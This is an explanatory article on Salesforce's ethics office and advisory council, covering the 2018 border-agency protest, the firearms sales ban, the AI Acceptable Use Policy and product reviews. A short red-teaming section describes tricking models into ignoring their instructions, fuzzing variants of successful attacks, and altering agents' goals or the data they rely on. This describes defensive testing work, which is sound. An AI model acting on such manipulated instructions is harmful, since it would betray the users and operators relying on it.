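# Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use and its Ethical Use Advisory Council

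## How the office began, who leads it and where it sits in the company

The Office of Ethical and Humane Use is a department of Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells software to other organisations. Its staff draft rules on what customers may do with that software and work with engineers to find possible harms in products still in development. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's co-founder and chief executive, announced the office in July 2018, weeks after employees protested against a contract with the US border agency. Paula Goldman has led it since January 2019. The Ethical Use Advisory Council, a separate body of employees, executives and outside experts, advises the office but has no power to make decisions.

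Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep customer records, track sales, answer complaints and send out marketing. Its newer Agentforce line consists of AI agents that carry out such tasks. Salesforce's *FY26 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports revenue of $41.5 billion in the year to January 2026, about 95% of it from subscriptions and support. Subscribers rent a service that Salesforce keeps running, on terms that Salesforce largely writes, so the company can in principle forbid a use or stop serving a customer. This helps explain why people ask a software seller about its customers' conduct. The tools are also general-purpose, so a program for handling customer requests can serve a shop's returns desk or a border force.

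### The letter of June 2018 and Benioff's answer

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal agency that polices the country's borders, began using Salesforce's customer-service program, Service Cloud, in March 2018, and Salesforce advertised this in a press release. By June the agency was in the news for separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. On 25 June employees sent Benioff a letter of protest, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Salesforce Workers Urge CEO to ‘Re-Examine’ Work With Customs and Border Protection*. "We cannot cede responsibility for the use of the technology we create," they wrote. They said CBP was using four Salesforce products to modernise its recruiting, engage with citizens and manage border activities, and that the border work on Service Cloud troubled them most.

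Meyer (2018) reported in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* that more than 650 people signed the petition. That was roughly 2% of a workforce of about 30,000. They wanted Benioff to re-examine the contract, speak out against the agency's practices, and produce a plan for examining how customers used all of Salesforce's products and how much harm those uses did. They did not explicitly demand that he cancel the contract. President Trump had already signed an order ending the family separations, but the signatories replied that this merely restored the earlier practice of detaining children with their parents.

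The fullest history of what followed is the World Economic Forum's case study *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022). It needs reading with some care because two of its four lead authors worked on Goldman's team, Salesforce has paid for two full-time staff at the Forum to lead the project behind it, and Benioff sits on the Forum's board of trustees. According to the study, the letter's writers called for changes to product design and development as well as policies on use, but the text that Gizmodo printed contains no request about design. The writers may have raised design in the conversations that followed, or people may later have read the purpose of the resulting office back into the letter. By 2020, one of the writers, the user researcher Emily Witt, was explaining to the public how the company's product teams could grade a feature's risks.

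Several other technology companies faced similar revolts. Google staff had petitioned against a Pentagon drone-imagery project that spring, Microsoft staff wanted their company to drop Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Amazon staff objected to selling face recognition to the police. Google said it would not renew its Pentagon contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Benioff, in a memo of 27 June, called the separations immoral but declined to reconsider the CBP contract because, he said, Salesforce's software played no part in them.

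In July he offered to create a department. According to the World Economic Forum study, he preferred a central office that could spot ethical issues early to playing "ethics whack-a-mole", settling each case as it arose somewhere in the business. He told the news site Recode, in remarks that HSToday quoted, that "we didn't have a way to have the conversation, and now we do". The employees had therefore won something close to the general examination they had requested of how customers use the products, but the contract that had prompted the letter stayed in force.

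### The guiding principles

The new office first produced a set of principles. Salesforce already had core values (at the time trust, customer success, innovation and equality), but Goldman later said they were not specific enough to settle hard cases. In the CBP dispute, for example, customer success conflicted with equality.

A few members of the company's Office of Equality did the drafting with outside consultants from a firm called Principia. They began from international agreements, among them the two UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and the UN's guiding principles for business. From these they drew up a shortlist. The consultants' own account, Principia Advisory's *Pioneering technology, responsibly*, adds that they tried the principles out on business decisions that Salesforce was facing at the time. The company then sent a survey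 to all 30,000 employees and invited them to rank the candidates. Five came out on top:

- **Human rights:** Salesforce works to ensure that the direct use of its technology upholds equal and inalienable protections.
- **Privacy:** it designs products so that customers can protect the data of individuals.
- **Safety:** it aims to protect people from direct harm caused by its technology.
- **Honesty:** it opposes the use of its technology to spread disinformation or conspiracy theories knowingly.
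- **Inclusion:** it seeks to create opportunity through equal access to technology.

The survey is some evidence that the principles reflect the staff's views, but its strength is hard to judge because the Forum's study reports how many people were invited and not how many replied. The study dates the principles to August 2018, before the employee survey in October, so the August version was presumably the shortlist. In October the company also commissioned a poll of 2,400 American consumers, 69% of whom wanted the companies they buy from to advocate for human rights. The study calls this a "clear business case" for the office.

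The word "direct" in the first and third principles matters because it allows Salesforce to keep the defence it made in June, that as far as the company knew, CBP was not using the software to separate families. That defence would have been much harder to maintain under a principle about contributing to harm or about a customer's general conduct.

### Goldman, Baxter and Gillum

Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer, ran the new office while the company looked for a permanent head. On 10 December 2018 Salesforce (2018) announced that it had hired Goldman as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, with the rank of vice president, starting on 7 January 2019. Most of the company's accounts date the office to 2018, but the 2026 proxy statement dates it to 2019, probably because Salesforce announced the hire in one year and Goldman started in the next.

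Goldman came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, where she had led impact investing (putting money into ventures for a social as well as a financial return) and then the Tech and Society Solutions Lab. Her Harvard doctorate in anthropology was on how unorthodox ideas become mainstream. She already knew the office because she had been one of the first outside members of its advisory council, so the company hired its ethics chief from among advisers it had picked itself. In 2022 she joined the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the president, and she later chaired its working group on generative AI. The UN Global Compact's 2026 speaker biography, *Paula Goldman*, lists her as still in the post, with the added title of executive vice president of product.

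Kathy Baxter began building an ethical AI practice at Salesforce in 2016, before the office existed. She had been a user researcher at Google, eBay and Oracle, and has co-written a handbook on user research methods. At first she gave talks and advised colleagues on bias, privacy and risk. According to the World Economic Forum's study, support grew slowly among employees and executives until the practice became a formal part of the AI research team. This part of the company's ethics work grew from the bottom up, independently of the border dispute. Baxter joined Goldman's organisation when the company merged its ethics teams. The Forum's 2025 profile, *Kathy Baxter*, gives her title as vice president and principal architect for responsible AI and technology. She also sits on an advisory council of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and has been a visiting fellow at the National Institute of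 Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

Rachel Gillum runs the policy side, which covers how customers may use the products. She has a doctorate from Stanford and held national security roles in the US government before working as a political consultant at RiceHadleyGatesManuel, where she advised executives. In 2020 she was a director in the office and helped manage the advisory council. By 2022 she was head of ethical use policy and a commissioner on the US Chamber of Commerce's AI commission. Salesforce's current profile, *Rachel Gillum*, is undated and lists her as a vice president leading the policy team.

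### From the equality office to the product organisation

Benioff first placed the office inside the Office of Equality. Prophet had joined in 2016 to lead the company's work on gender, LGBTQ and racial equality, and he reported directly to Benioff (Zarya, 2016, *Marc Benioff*). Goldman reported to Prophet, which put her two levels below the chief executive.

In 2018 the people doing related work were in separate parts of a large Salesforce division called Tech, Marketing and Product. Baxter's practice was part of AI research, and the product accessibility team was part of user experience. The company later moved Goldman's office into that division, under a unit for product strategy and operations, and put her in charge of the other teams. The Forum's study gives no date for the move, but its chart for 2021 shows one office with three branches. The first is Ethics by Design, the programme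 for finding and reducing a product's possible harms while engineers are building it, which included ethical AI. The second covers accessibility and inclusive design, and the third is use policy. Goldman describes the same three parts of her team in an undated interview that Salesforce published.

Salesforce's stated reason for the move was to gain influence over product policy, design and development, which is a good but limited argument. An ethics team in another department tends to rely on others to tell it about a feature, and often hears late, when changes are expensive. A team inside the product organisation can get its checks into the plan. Every team and employee at Salesforce writes a planning document called a V2MOM (vision, values, methods, obstacles, measures), which all colleagues can read, and Goldman's staff persuade product leaders to include ethics goals in theirs. A team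 might commit to submitting a feature for ethics review, or to publishing a model card, a short public document on what an AI model is for and where it should not be used. More recently, Salesforce told the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that product managers from the office lead its Trusted AI Review, which assesses the risks of its AI products.

But keeping the office separate from the product group also has value. Product executives are responsible for shipping things that sell. An ethics chief who is also an executive vice president of product belongs to the group whose work her staff review, so when she holds up a launch, she delays her own colleagues' work. Prophet had no product to ship and a direct line to Benioff. The Forum's study credits that arrangement with giving the team influence at the company's highest level but doesn't argue for keeping it, which is unsurprising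 given who helped to write the study.

Which position is better depends on the kind of problem. For flaws in design, such as a marketing tool that lets a customer target people by race, closeness to the engineers probably matters more than independence from them, and seems worth the loss of Prophet's protection. Goldman's rise from vice president to executive vice president also suggests that the move did not lower her standing. But the June 2018 dispute was about whether to keep a customer. Early access to product plans does not help with that decision, which lay with Benioff under both arrangements.

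### The board committee

The office also has contact with the board of directors. Salesforce's *2020 Proxy Statement* (2020) lists a Privacy & Ethical Use Committee of three directors, led by Neelie Kroes, a former vice president of the European Commission. All three were independent, meaning they had no material ties to the company beyond their board seats. The committee met three times that year, while the committee that sets executive pay met eighteen times. By 2022, Goldman's office was meeting the Privacy & Ethical Use Committee every quarter.

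In December 2022, three months after the Forum published its study, the board merged the committee with the one for cybersecurity, according to Salesforce's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023). It named the merged committee the Cybersecurity & Privacy Committee, dropping "ethical use" from the title. Kroes stayed on as chair. The members now included Parker Harris, Salesforce's co-founder and at the time its chief technology officer, so the directors overseeing ethical use were no longer all independent.

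The duty survived the merger of the two committees. In the 2026 proxy statement, Salesforce tells shareholders that the committee oversees "privacy and ethical use of technology matters", holds primary responsibility for AI policies and programmes, and receives quarterly updates from the Chief Ethical & Humane Use Officer. According to the lead independent director's letter, the board also revised its committee charters to set out such oversight duties. This is formally a wider remit than the old committee had, but the time available has hardly grown. In the year of the merger, the two separate committees and their successor met nine times in total. In the year to January 2026, the single committee met eight times and had to cover cybersecurity, privacy, ethics and AI.

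A shareholder resolution in the database of the PRI, an investor network for responsible investment, asks the board to report on whether Salesforce's AI complies with the company's human-rights commitments and its own principles. In PRI's *AI-Related Human Rights Risks at Salesforce.com, inc*, the sponsors complain that the company relies mainly on Goldman's office and on workshops, and publishes no audits or impact assessments. Salesforce released its first report on trusted AI and agents in 2025, but the report describes the company's principles, policies and decision-making structures and is not an audit of their results. The resolution did not reach a vote at the 2026 annual meeting, where the only shareholder proposal on the ballot concerned the method of electing directors.

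## The advisory council: its members, its procedure and the firearms rule

Salesforce had its Ethical Use Advisory Council by December 2018, although some accounts date it to 2019. When Salesforce announced Goldman's appointment that month, it noted that she had served on the council, and Tony Prophet praised her work there. Benioff had announced the office only that July, so the council must have started between July and December. The World Economic Forum's study also places the council before Goldman's hiring.

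According to the study, the office's first cases concerned what customers could do with Salesforce's technology. Its staff concluded that no single person or company could settle such questions and they should hear as many views as possible before recommending anything to the leadership.

### Members, meetings and pay

Salesforce chooses the council's internal members, both front-line staff and executives, from a wide range of jobs across its global business. It invites external members for their expertise in areas such as human rights or AI ethics. Rachel Gillum manages the council. According to her biography at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the external members are experts from the United Nations, Freedom House (an American organisation that rates political freedom in each country), universities and other institutions.

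Salesforce has not published a list of the council's members. Goldman appears to be the only outsider whose membership is public, and she gave up that role when she joined the company. A current Salesforce web page on responsible AI still lists the council among the company's governance structures but does not name its members.

Without a public list of members, nobody outside the company can tell how many the council has or whether outsiders outnumber staff. "From the United Nations" could mean a serving official, a former one or someone who once did contract work there. Outsiders also can't check for conflicts of interest. By 2022 Salesforce had given more than $530 million in grants and had donated to over 54,000 nonprofits and educational institutions, so a member's employer could easily be among the recipients. The public would learn that an adviser had resigned in protest only if the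 adviser chose to speak.

Other companies have been more open. Google (2019) published the names and biographies of the experts on its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Employees objected to one of them, and Google dissolved the council within two weeks. The episode gives companies a reason to keep names private, but it also shows why publishing them matters, because employees could not have objected to an appointment they did not know about.

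The full Salesforce council meets every quarter, and smaller groups of members meet more often on urgent or specialised topics. The company pays outside members and employee members below the rank of vice president, out of respect for their time and expertise. According to the Forum's study, the pay should not affect their ability to hold the company to account. The study does not give the amount, the length of an appointment or the grounds on which Salesforce can end one.

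### From a concern to a rule

Almost everything known about the council's procedure comes from that one study. Rayce Smallwood and Christina Zhang of Goldman's team were its lead authors, and they wrote it with Brian Green of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University and Emily Ratté of the Forum. Smallwood and Zhang were describing their own department, so they were well placed to know the steps but had less reason to dwell on failures. The study mentions no recommendation that the company's leaders rejected and gives no count of the cases the office has handled.

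A case begins when the policy staff find a problem in their own research or when an employee raises one. Employees can send an email, use a Slack channel, ask for a private conversation or log a question in a confidential portal shared with the legal team. The study lists no such route for people outside the company who think a customer's use of the software has harmed them.

The staff then triage the case, which means deciding how urgent it is and whether it needs more work. They consider how much harm could occur, how soon, to whom, and what anyone could do about it. Sometimes an existing policy or another team can already answer the question. If there is no precedent, the staff investigate with a framework of five questions:

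- How directly is the use of Salesforce's technology linked to the harm?
- How strongly does the use conflict with the company's values or guiding principles?
- How much would the proposed action do to stop or reduce the harm?
- Which legal and political issues arise around the world?
- What are other leading technology companies doing about it?

The council helped to develop this framework as well as to use it. Principia Advisory, the consultancy that helped to draft the guiding principles, says the Salesforce team drew on the council's help and a set of test cases.

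The questions are sensible, but the study does not weight them, so two people could give the same answers to all five and still disagree about what to do. The question about directness repeats the limit in the guiding principles. The question about other companies is the oddest of the five as a test of ethics, because it makes a ban easier once a competitor has adopted one and makes a practice harder to challenge if the whole industry tolerates it. It is still useful in practice, because a rule that only one supplier enforces may do little except send customers elsewhere.

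To answer the questions, the staff may run focus groups, hold listening sessions, interview people at length, or meet advocacy groups and outside specialists. They take a draft recommendation to a subcommittee of the council, which comments and asks for more information. The subcommittee usually meets several times before its members agree. The recommendation then goes to the chief executive for a decision. In 2022 two people made that decision, because Benioff was sharing the post.

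If the leadership approves, the office works with teams including sales, legal and government affairs to write the change into the Acceptable Use Policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of Salesforce products. Staff notify customers who may be affected and try to help those in breach to comply.

The office controls much of what the council sees. Its staff decide which concerns are urgent enough to bring, do the research and write the draft. Members can ask for more and can change the result, but a concern the office sets aside at triage may never reach them. Some filtering is unavoidable for a body that meets in full four times a year. This filtering would be less worrying if members could also put items on the agenda themselves, but the study does not address whether they can.

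Salesforce also makes these decisions for products rather than individual customers. The office asks whether anyone should be able to use the software for a given purpose, and the answer applies to every customer. This protects customers from arbitrary treatment and makes it harder for a large customer to buy an exception. But it is poorly suited to complaints about one organisation's conduct, such as the employees' 2018 letter about the border agency. To act on that letter, the office would need a general rule that covers the agency's use of the software and that the company is willing to apply to everyone else.

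### The ban on selling certain firearms

The study gives one example of a rule that came out of this process. In April 2019, Salesforce quietly changed its Acceptable Use Policy to bar customers from using its software to sell certain guns. The Washington Post first reported the change at the end of May, in a story the Daily Herald also ran under the title *How tech giant is wading into fight over Second Amendment*.

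The original clause, quoted in Fox Business' *Salesforce.com Won't Sell Software to Some Gun-Selling Companies*, applied worldwide and barred customers from using a service to "transact online sales" of the listed items to private citizens, so it did not cover sales to police forces and armies. The list included automatic firearms and many semi-automatic ones, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger and reload themselves. It covered a semi-automatic gun with a detachable magazine if the gun had any one of several features, including a folding stock, a flash suppressor or, on a rifle, a pistol grip. It also covered magazines that hold more than ten rounds, even when sold separately.

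The firearms rule covered many guns and magazines commonly sold in the United States. The Washington Free Beacon's *Salesforce Latest to Institute Corporate Gun Control* noted that the criteria covered the AR-15, the country's most popular rifle, and that magazines of the banned size come standard with most handguns and rifles sold there. The rule did not cover typical bolt-action hunting rifles, revolvers or pump-action shotguns.

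Press accounts made the ban sound broader than its wording. The Free Beacon wrote that Salesforce would no longer do business with anyone who sold such guns, and the Post described the company as telling retailers to choose between the rifles and the software. The clause restricted what customers did with the service, so read literally, it allowed a shop to sell rifles without Salesforce and use Salesforce to sell other goods. In practice, a retailer that runs its marketing, customer service and orders through one system may find it hard to keep rifle sales separate, and the Post reported that the ban covered all three.

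The rule applied immediately to new customers and to some existing ones when their contracts expired. A spokeswoman, Gina Sheibley, said the number of existing customers affected was small but would not name them. The Post gave the example of Camping World, an outdoor retailer that Salesforce advertised as a leading customer and whose Gander Outdoors business sold semi-automatic guns and large magazines. Tom Roderick, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel Nicolaus, estimated that Camping World spent more than $1 million a year on Salesforce's e-commerce software. The Post reported that switching suppliers could cost double that, because the company would have to move its data, reconfigure its systems and retrain its staff. Both figures are outsiders' estimates, as Camping World did not respond to the newspaper. If they are roughly right, the retailer would still have faced most of the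 expense when its contract expired, though it would have had time to prepare.

The ban remains in the version of the policy dated 8 July 2025, which forbids customers to use a service to "commercially advertise or sell" the listed items (Salesforce, 2025). This wording is wider than that of 2019 because it covers advertising and no longer mentions online sales. The list also includes 3D-printed guns, firearms without serial numbers, rifles in the very large .50 BMG calibre, and blueprints for making guns at home. Any violation of the policy is a material breach of the customer's contract.

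### Praise, objections and the company's reply

Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat who had sponsored the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, welcomed the rule. In *Feinstein Applauds Salesforce Joining Effort to End Gun Violence*, a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she said that companies were filling a void left by Republicans who refused to act. She grouped Salesforce with Walmart and Dick's Sporting Goods, which had stopped selling assault weapons and raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21.

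Gun groups objected to what Feinstein praised, a company doing something Congress had declined to do. Mark Oliva of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade group, called the policy "virtue signaling" and said it discriminated against gun owners, whose rights the Second Amendment protects. The amendment restricts governments, not software companies, so his complaint is better understood as an objection to the power of a large supplier.

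Alan Gottlieb, who chaired the gun-rights group Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms, made that argument more directly in a statement that the Washington Free Beacon quoted. He said the retailers were selling legal products in line with federal law, and that a company that could refuse to serve them over one product could later blacklist another. He suggested that this might be restraint of trade and that Congress should step in.

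Danhof raised the objection at Salesforce's annual meeting in June 2019 (Danhof, 2019, *Salesforce Shareholder Meeting*). Speaking for the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, he supported a proposal to bring a wider range of political opinion onto the board. He cited the gun rule as one of several liberal positions the company had taken, and warned that existing clients might leave and new ones might look elsewhere. Salesforce still had the rule six years later, which suggests that the company could tolerate any loss of business.

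Benioff declined to comment to the Post. A Salesforce spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had changed the policy after reviewing similar ones in the industry and talking to "internal and external stakeholders". Shopify, which provides software for online shops, had barred sales of automatic and semi-automatic weapons the year before, and eBay and Amazon already prohibited firearm sales on their sites.

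None of this answers Gottlieb's question about where such bans would stop. The five-question framework does not limit the office to a particular kind of product. It gives the company a way to think through the next case, but customers cannot use it to predict what that case will be. The secrecy about members also weakens the reply to Danhof, because the company could have rebutted the charge of groupthink by showing that people who disagreed with Benioff about guns had taken part.

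### How much the council had to do with it

The Forum's study credits the council's framework with enabling the ban. In 2019 the Post could not establish whether Goldman had helped to develop the ban. She had started only three months before the policy changed, though the council was older and could have discussed guns before she arrived. The spokesperson's statement also fits the procedure, as it mentions a comparison with other companies and talks with outsiders, but it does not mention the council or the office.

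The council probably did discuss the rule, but it is much less certain that this made any difference, because Benioff, the chief executive, had long opposed these weapons. The day after the Parkland school shooting in February 2018, he wrote on Twitter that the AR-15 should be banned, and a month later he pledged $1 million to March for Our Lives, a group campaigning for gun control.

The ban was also an easy case under the five questions. An online shop built on Salesforce's software uses it to process the sale itself, about as direct a link as a software company can have to what its customers sell. Competitors had already acted, and few existing customers stood to lose anything. The ban was weaker on its likely effect, because retailers could move to another supplier and the guns remained legal. The available accounts include no estimate of whether the rule reduced gun sales. This example,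 which the company's own staff helped to choose, is therefore good evidence that the process can produce a clear and lasting rule, but poor evidence that the council can change the mind of an executive who disagrees or persuade the company to give up a lot of revenue.

### The argument over a body that only advises

In an interview published by Salesforce (2023), Goldman said that the company does not have all the answers and has to find them with the communities it works with. Her team asks the council what responsible technology looks like, which areas the company should enter or avoid, and what limits it should set on its products. She expected some of the answers to be wrong, but hoped that involving people early would help the company correct its mistakes faster. According to the Forum's study, members do not always agree, and this disagreement is the main value of the arrangement because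 the office hears objections before it makes a recommendation.

The council does not need a vote to provide these benefits. There is also a reasonable argument against giving it one, because executives, unlike outside advisers who meet once a quarter, answer to the board and the shareholders for what the company does. Advisers may also speak more freely when they are not responsible for the result.

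Critics can object that the council's members are paid, mostly unnamed and unable to decide anything. Pay is the least serious complaint. Without it, the council would draw more heavily on people whose employers can afford to lend them out, and junior staff would do extra work for nothing beside executives on far higher salaries. Whether Salesforce can quietly drop an adviser who becomes inconvenient matters more. Front-line employees on the council are under even greater pressure, since the company controls their careers as well as their fees.

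The council's secrecy and lack of power do more damage together than either does alone. An advisory body can have influence if its advice is public, because an executive who rejects it has to explain why, or if it has some power to block decisions. Salesforce's council has neither public advice nor blocking power, so the leadership can overrule it without anyone outside knowing they disagreed. The company could fix much of this without giving up any authority by naming the members who agree to be named and reporting each year how many recommendations reached the chief executive and how many he turned down.

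## Limits on customers' use of AI and the testing of AI products

The office's policy staff write contract terms on what customers may do with Salesforce's AI, and its product staff review and test AI features before launch. The contract terms apply to what customers do after the sale, but they work only if someone notices a breach. Testing finds only the faults that testers think to look for, though it needs no cooperation from customers.

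### The AI Acceptable Use Policy

Salesforce released its first AI Acceptable Use Policy on 23 August 2023, according to Crouse's *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Salesforce unveils updated AI acceptable use policy* (2023) listed child abuse, deepfakes, predictive profiling of protected groups and automated decisions with legal consequences among the banned uses.

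In its announcement, Salesforce said it had consulted a subcommittee of the council, along with partners, industry leaders and developers, before releasing the policy. It did not say what the subcommittee advised or whether the advice changed any clause. It also gave a commercial reason for the policy, which was to meet the expectations of partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because Salesforce relies partly on other companies' models, it would probably have included some of these rules whatever the council thought.

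The company revised the policy for AI agents in 2024, and the version dated 5 August 2025 appears to be the latest. It covers all of Salesforce's AI services and any outside products that work with them. Salesforce (2025) forbids customers to use these services to:

- make automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a human makes the final decision and the customer is open about the AI's part in it
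- generate individual advice that a licensed professional would normally give, such as legal, financial or medical advice
- predict a person's protected characteristics or categorise people by them (the list includes race, religion, health and political opinions, but also financial status and likelihood of committing a crime)
- analyse images or recordings of people for biometric identifiers such as faces, fingerprints and voiceprints
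- build facial recognition databases, or run live biometric recognition in public places for law enforcement unless the law expressly allows it
- score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or infer the emotions of employees and students except for medical or safety reasons.

Several of these clauses closely follow bans in the European Union's AI Act that took effect in February 2025. The clause on predicting crime from personality traits matches the Act nearly word for word. European customers had to obey those bans anyway, so the policy matters more elsewhere, where it holds customers to standards their own legislatures may never have adopted.

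Some further bans apply only to generative AI. Customers may not use it for sexual content, for political campaign material aimed at the public, or to develop, advertise or sell weapons on the United States Munitions List, the government's list of military goods under export control. The weapons clause does not cover the use of weapons. In April 2025 Salesforce (2025) told the OECD that its AI policy also described the generative tools as not intended for uses that could kill people or cause catastrophic damage, "including through warfare". The August text has no such passage. Salesforce's general Acceptable Use Policy still bans any activity in which the use or failure of a service may cause death or serious injury. That ban probably covers most of the same uses, but a military customer would now have to infer that it applies to warfare.

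Customers must also tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, such as an Agentforce agent or a voice bot, unless there is a "human in the loop". The policy does not define that phrase, so a customer could claim the exception because an employee glances at the bot's replies. Customers also may not present AI-generated content as human work. The office's guiding principles have moved toward disclosure too. In its first report on trusted AI, Salesforce (2025) listed transparency, including about AI-generated content, in place of the 2018 principle of honesty.

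### A lender that refuses applicants

A bank would breach the policy if it let an Agentforce agent read loan applications and refuse the weak ones. The policy does not define a "similarly significant" effect, but the phrase comes from European data protection law, where the automatic refusal of credit is a standard example.

A lender could comply with the policy by having a loan officer make each final decision and consider more than the AI agent's recommendation. It would also have to give applicants the right to an explanation of the agent's role and the main reasons for the decision. A payday lender could not comply this way, because the policy bans the use of AI for automated payday lending decisions even when a human makes the final decision.

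An ordinary bank's human review may not be real. The policy does not allow an officer to confirm two hundred refusals a day without opening a file, because that officer is not considering other factors. But Salesforce would have to see how the bank's staff work to know this was happening. The refused applicant would struggle to enforce the contract because they are not a party to it.

The clause on protected characteristics lists financial status, so read literally it bars a lender from using Salesforce's AI to sort applicants by how much money they have, whether or not a loan officer is involved. The clause makes exceptions for detecting fraud and security breaches, but not for credit. Salesforce sells software to lenders, so it is unlikely to have meant this. Presumably it applies the clause more narrowly, which leaves customers to guess where the limit is.

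Some lenders already use these agents for tasks close to the policy's limits. PenFed, a US credit union for military members and their families, has an agent that evaluates account balances, checks loan applications and transfers funds, according to CX Dive. Nothing suggests that it refuses anyone a loan. "Checks" might mean telling a member an application's status, which the policy allows, or assessing the application, which would fall under the rules on automated decisions.

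### Finding and punishing a breach

A breach of either the AI policy or the general policy is a material breach, so Salesforce can normally end the contract. The AI policy itself does not provide for warnings, suspensions or appeals before termination. Salesforce can change the rules at any time by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately.

Detection seems to depend largely on reports. Salesforce told the OECD that staff track each report, check it against the Acceptable Use Policy and keep a log. Automatic filters score AI output for hate speech, threats and similar content, but a polite letter refusing a loan would not trigger them. The fullest record of what an AI system did is an audit trail of prompts and responses, stored in the customer's account and under the customer's control. The outside models keep no copy. Businesses want this privacy, and Salesforce advertises it,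 but it leaves much of the evidence of misuse with the customer who would be accused.

People outside the company can complain through an ethics hotline, which Salesforce's report for the year to January 2026 describes as open to all stakeholders. However, the hotline exists to uphold a code of conduct for the company's own employees, officers and directors. A refused loan applicant would also need to know that the lender used Salesforce, and the disclosure rule requires the lender to reveal only that it uses AI, not whose. The company's 2025 report on trusted AI describes the office's eight-step policy process, which includes enforcement, but does not include the number of breaches found or customers dropped.

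### Warnings, model cards and reviews

Baxter's side of the work tries to build safeguards into the product. When a Salesforce marketing tool generates an audience, for example, it leaves demographic attributes unticked, so marketers have to tick them to target people by age or sex. Einstein Discovery, an older forecasting tool, can warn users that a field such as postcode is closely correlated with one they have marked as sensitive, such as race. In a city with segregated housing, a model can still discriminate by race through addresses even if it isn't given data on race. These measures make bias harder to introduce by accident, but customers can still tick the box or ignore the warning.

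Salesforce publishes model cards for customers, which it says cover a model's inputs and outputs, the conditions in which it works best and the ethical considerations in using it (Salesforce, 2026). The company had published cards for several of its predictive models by April 2025, and over the following year it added cards for its generative and agentic models. The cards cover only models that Salesforce owns, so a customer whose agent runs on another company's model has to rely on that company for equivalent information. A model card also cannot describe how an agent will behave once a customer has connected it to the customer's own data and instructions.

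The office's main check is the Trusted AI Review. A product team answers questions about its feature, and the resulting score determines whether the feature needs a closer look. If it does, a product manager from the office works through the ways it could cause harm and rates each risk with and without the proposed safeguards. A separate testing team may check that the safeguards work. The office then files unresolved problems in the system engineers use for software bugs, each with an owner, a severity score and a deadline. Salesforce says a serious problem can block or delay a launch. Using the bug system is sensible because engineers already have to deal with bugs but can easily forget a memo from an ethics team.

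The report's case studies are more candid than most corporate documents of this kind. One covers an Agentforce feature that emails potential buyers, answers their questions and books calls. The reviewers worried that it might send messages no manager had approved, so by default it sends emails in delayed batches that a manager can read first. They also admitted that managers had trouble seeing what the agent was doing overall, because the feature stored each email in the individual recipient's record. Tools to fix this were still in development. More awkwardly, according to a footnote elsewhere in the report, the company had disabled data masking for agents. Masking hides personal details before a prompt goes to an outside model, and the main text presents it as a core protection.

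In the year to January 2026, the office reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and 240 customer-facing features before deployment. That is more than two per working day, so the automated triage must be settling a large share of them. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents*, a summary of its second report on trusted AI from May 2026, repeats the totals. Neither account gives the number of features the office stopped, delayed or sent back, which would be better evidence of its influence than the number it reviewed. Agentforce is also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies manage their AI programmes. The certification does not show that a given agent is safe.

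Another body, the AI Trust Council, meets every two weeks and includes executives from security, engineering, legal, ethics and other departments. Salesforce says it set up this council to align and speed up decisions on AI products. The Ethical Use Advisory Council meets quarterly, so it can hardly follow individual launches.

### Red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its faults. Salesforce's testers usually begin with standard benchmarks. If a model scores badly on toxicity, for example, they try to provoke toxic text to learn what sort it produces and how easily. They look for malicious use, such as tricking the model into ignoring its instructions, and for harm that an ordinary user might cause by accident. People do some of the testing by hand, in hackathons and through rewards for reporting faults. The team also uses fuzzing,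 which means generating large numbers of random variations on attacks that have worked.

Salesforce told the OECD that its teams had carried out 19 internal and 2 external exercises on its generative AI by September 2024. It said that testing before launch had cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in an AI marketing feature, and that work with a systems integrator, a firm that installs software for other businesses, had reduced biased outputs from 69% to 4%.

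Both results compare rates of bad output before and after a fix, but they are hard to interpret because Salesforce did not report how many prompts the testers used, who judged the answers or what counted as biased. It gave no starting rate for the 35% reduction, which could be a fall from 20% to 13% or from 2% to 1.3%. The 69% starting rate in the other result is so high that the testers had probably chosen prompts to provoke bias, which would make it a poor guide to what ordinary users would have seen. The fall to 4% is impressive if the testers used new prompts the second time, but much less so if engineers had tuned the fix to the old ones. Salesforce also chose which results to publish, and the 21 exercises must have produced more than these.

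The figures are also out of date, because the count ended a month before Salesforce put Agentforce, its AI agent product, on general sale in October 2024. Before launching the customer-service version, Salesforce asked employees around the world to invent detailed personas and talk to the agent in character, looking for subtler forms of bias than a scripted test would find. Its security staff have attacked agents by trying to change their goals or corrupt the information they rely on. The company has described these methods but not the results, and the trusted AI section of its 2026 stakeholder report contains no newer count of exercises and no rate of harmful output. An agent that transfers money can also do harm without using offensive language, so the more useful figure would be how often agents take wrong or unauthorised actions.

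### What Goldman and Baxter argue in public

Goldman's main argument is that people should keep certain decisions however capable AI becomes. Her book *Manage the Machine*, published on 15 September 2026, advises managers on which tasks to hand to AI and where humans should take the lead, with examples from companies including Walmart and Nike. Introducing the book, she writes that human leadership and judgment matter more as AI grows more powerful. She believes that keeping people at the centre gets the best results, but that companies have to choose to do it.

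The five guidelines for generative AI that she and Baxter published in 2023 take a similar position. The guideline on empowerment says that full automation is best for some tasks, while for others AI should support a person or human judgment is essential. The ban on automated decisions makes the need for human judgment a contract term. The boundary is hard to set, as the rule on professional advice shows. The August 2025 policy bans customers from using AI to generate any individual legal or financial advice, though they may use it to help a professional with tasks such as summaries. The company's May 2026 summary describes a looser rule, under which AI may generate such advice if a qualified professional reviews and approves it.

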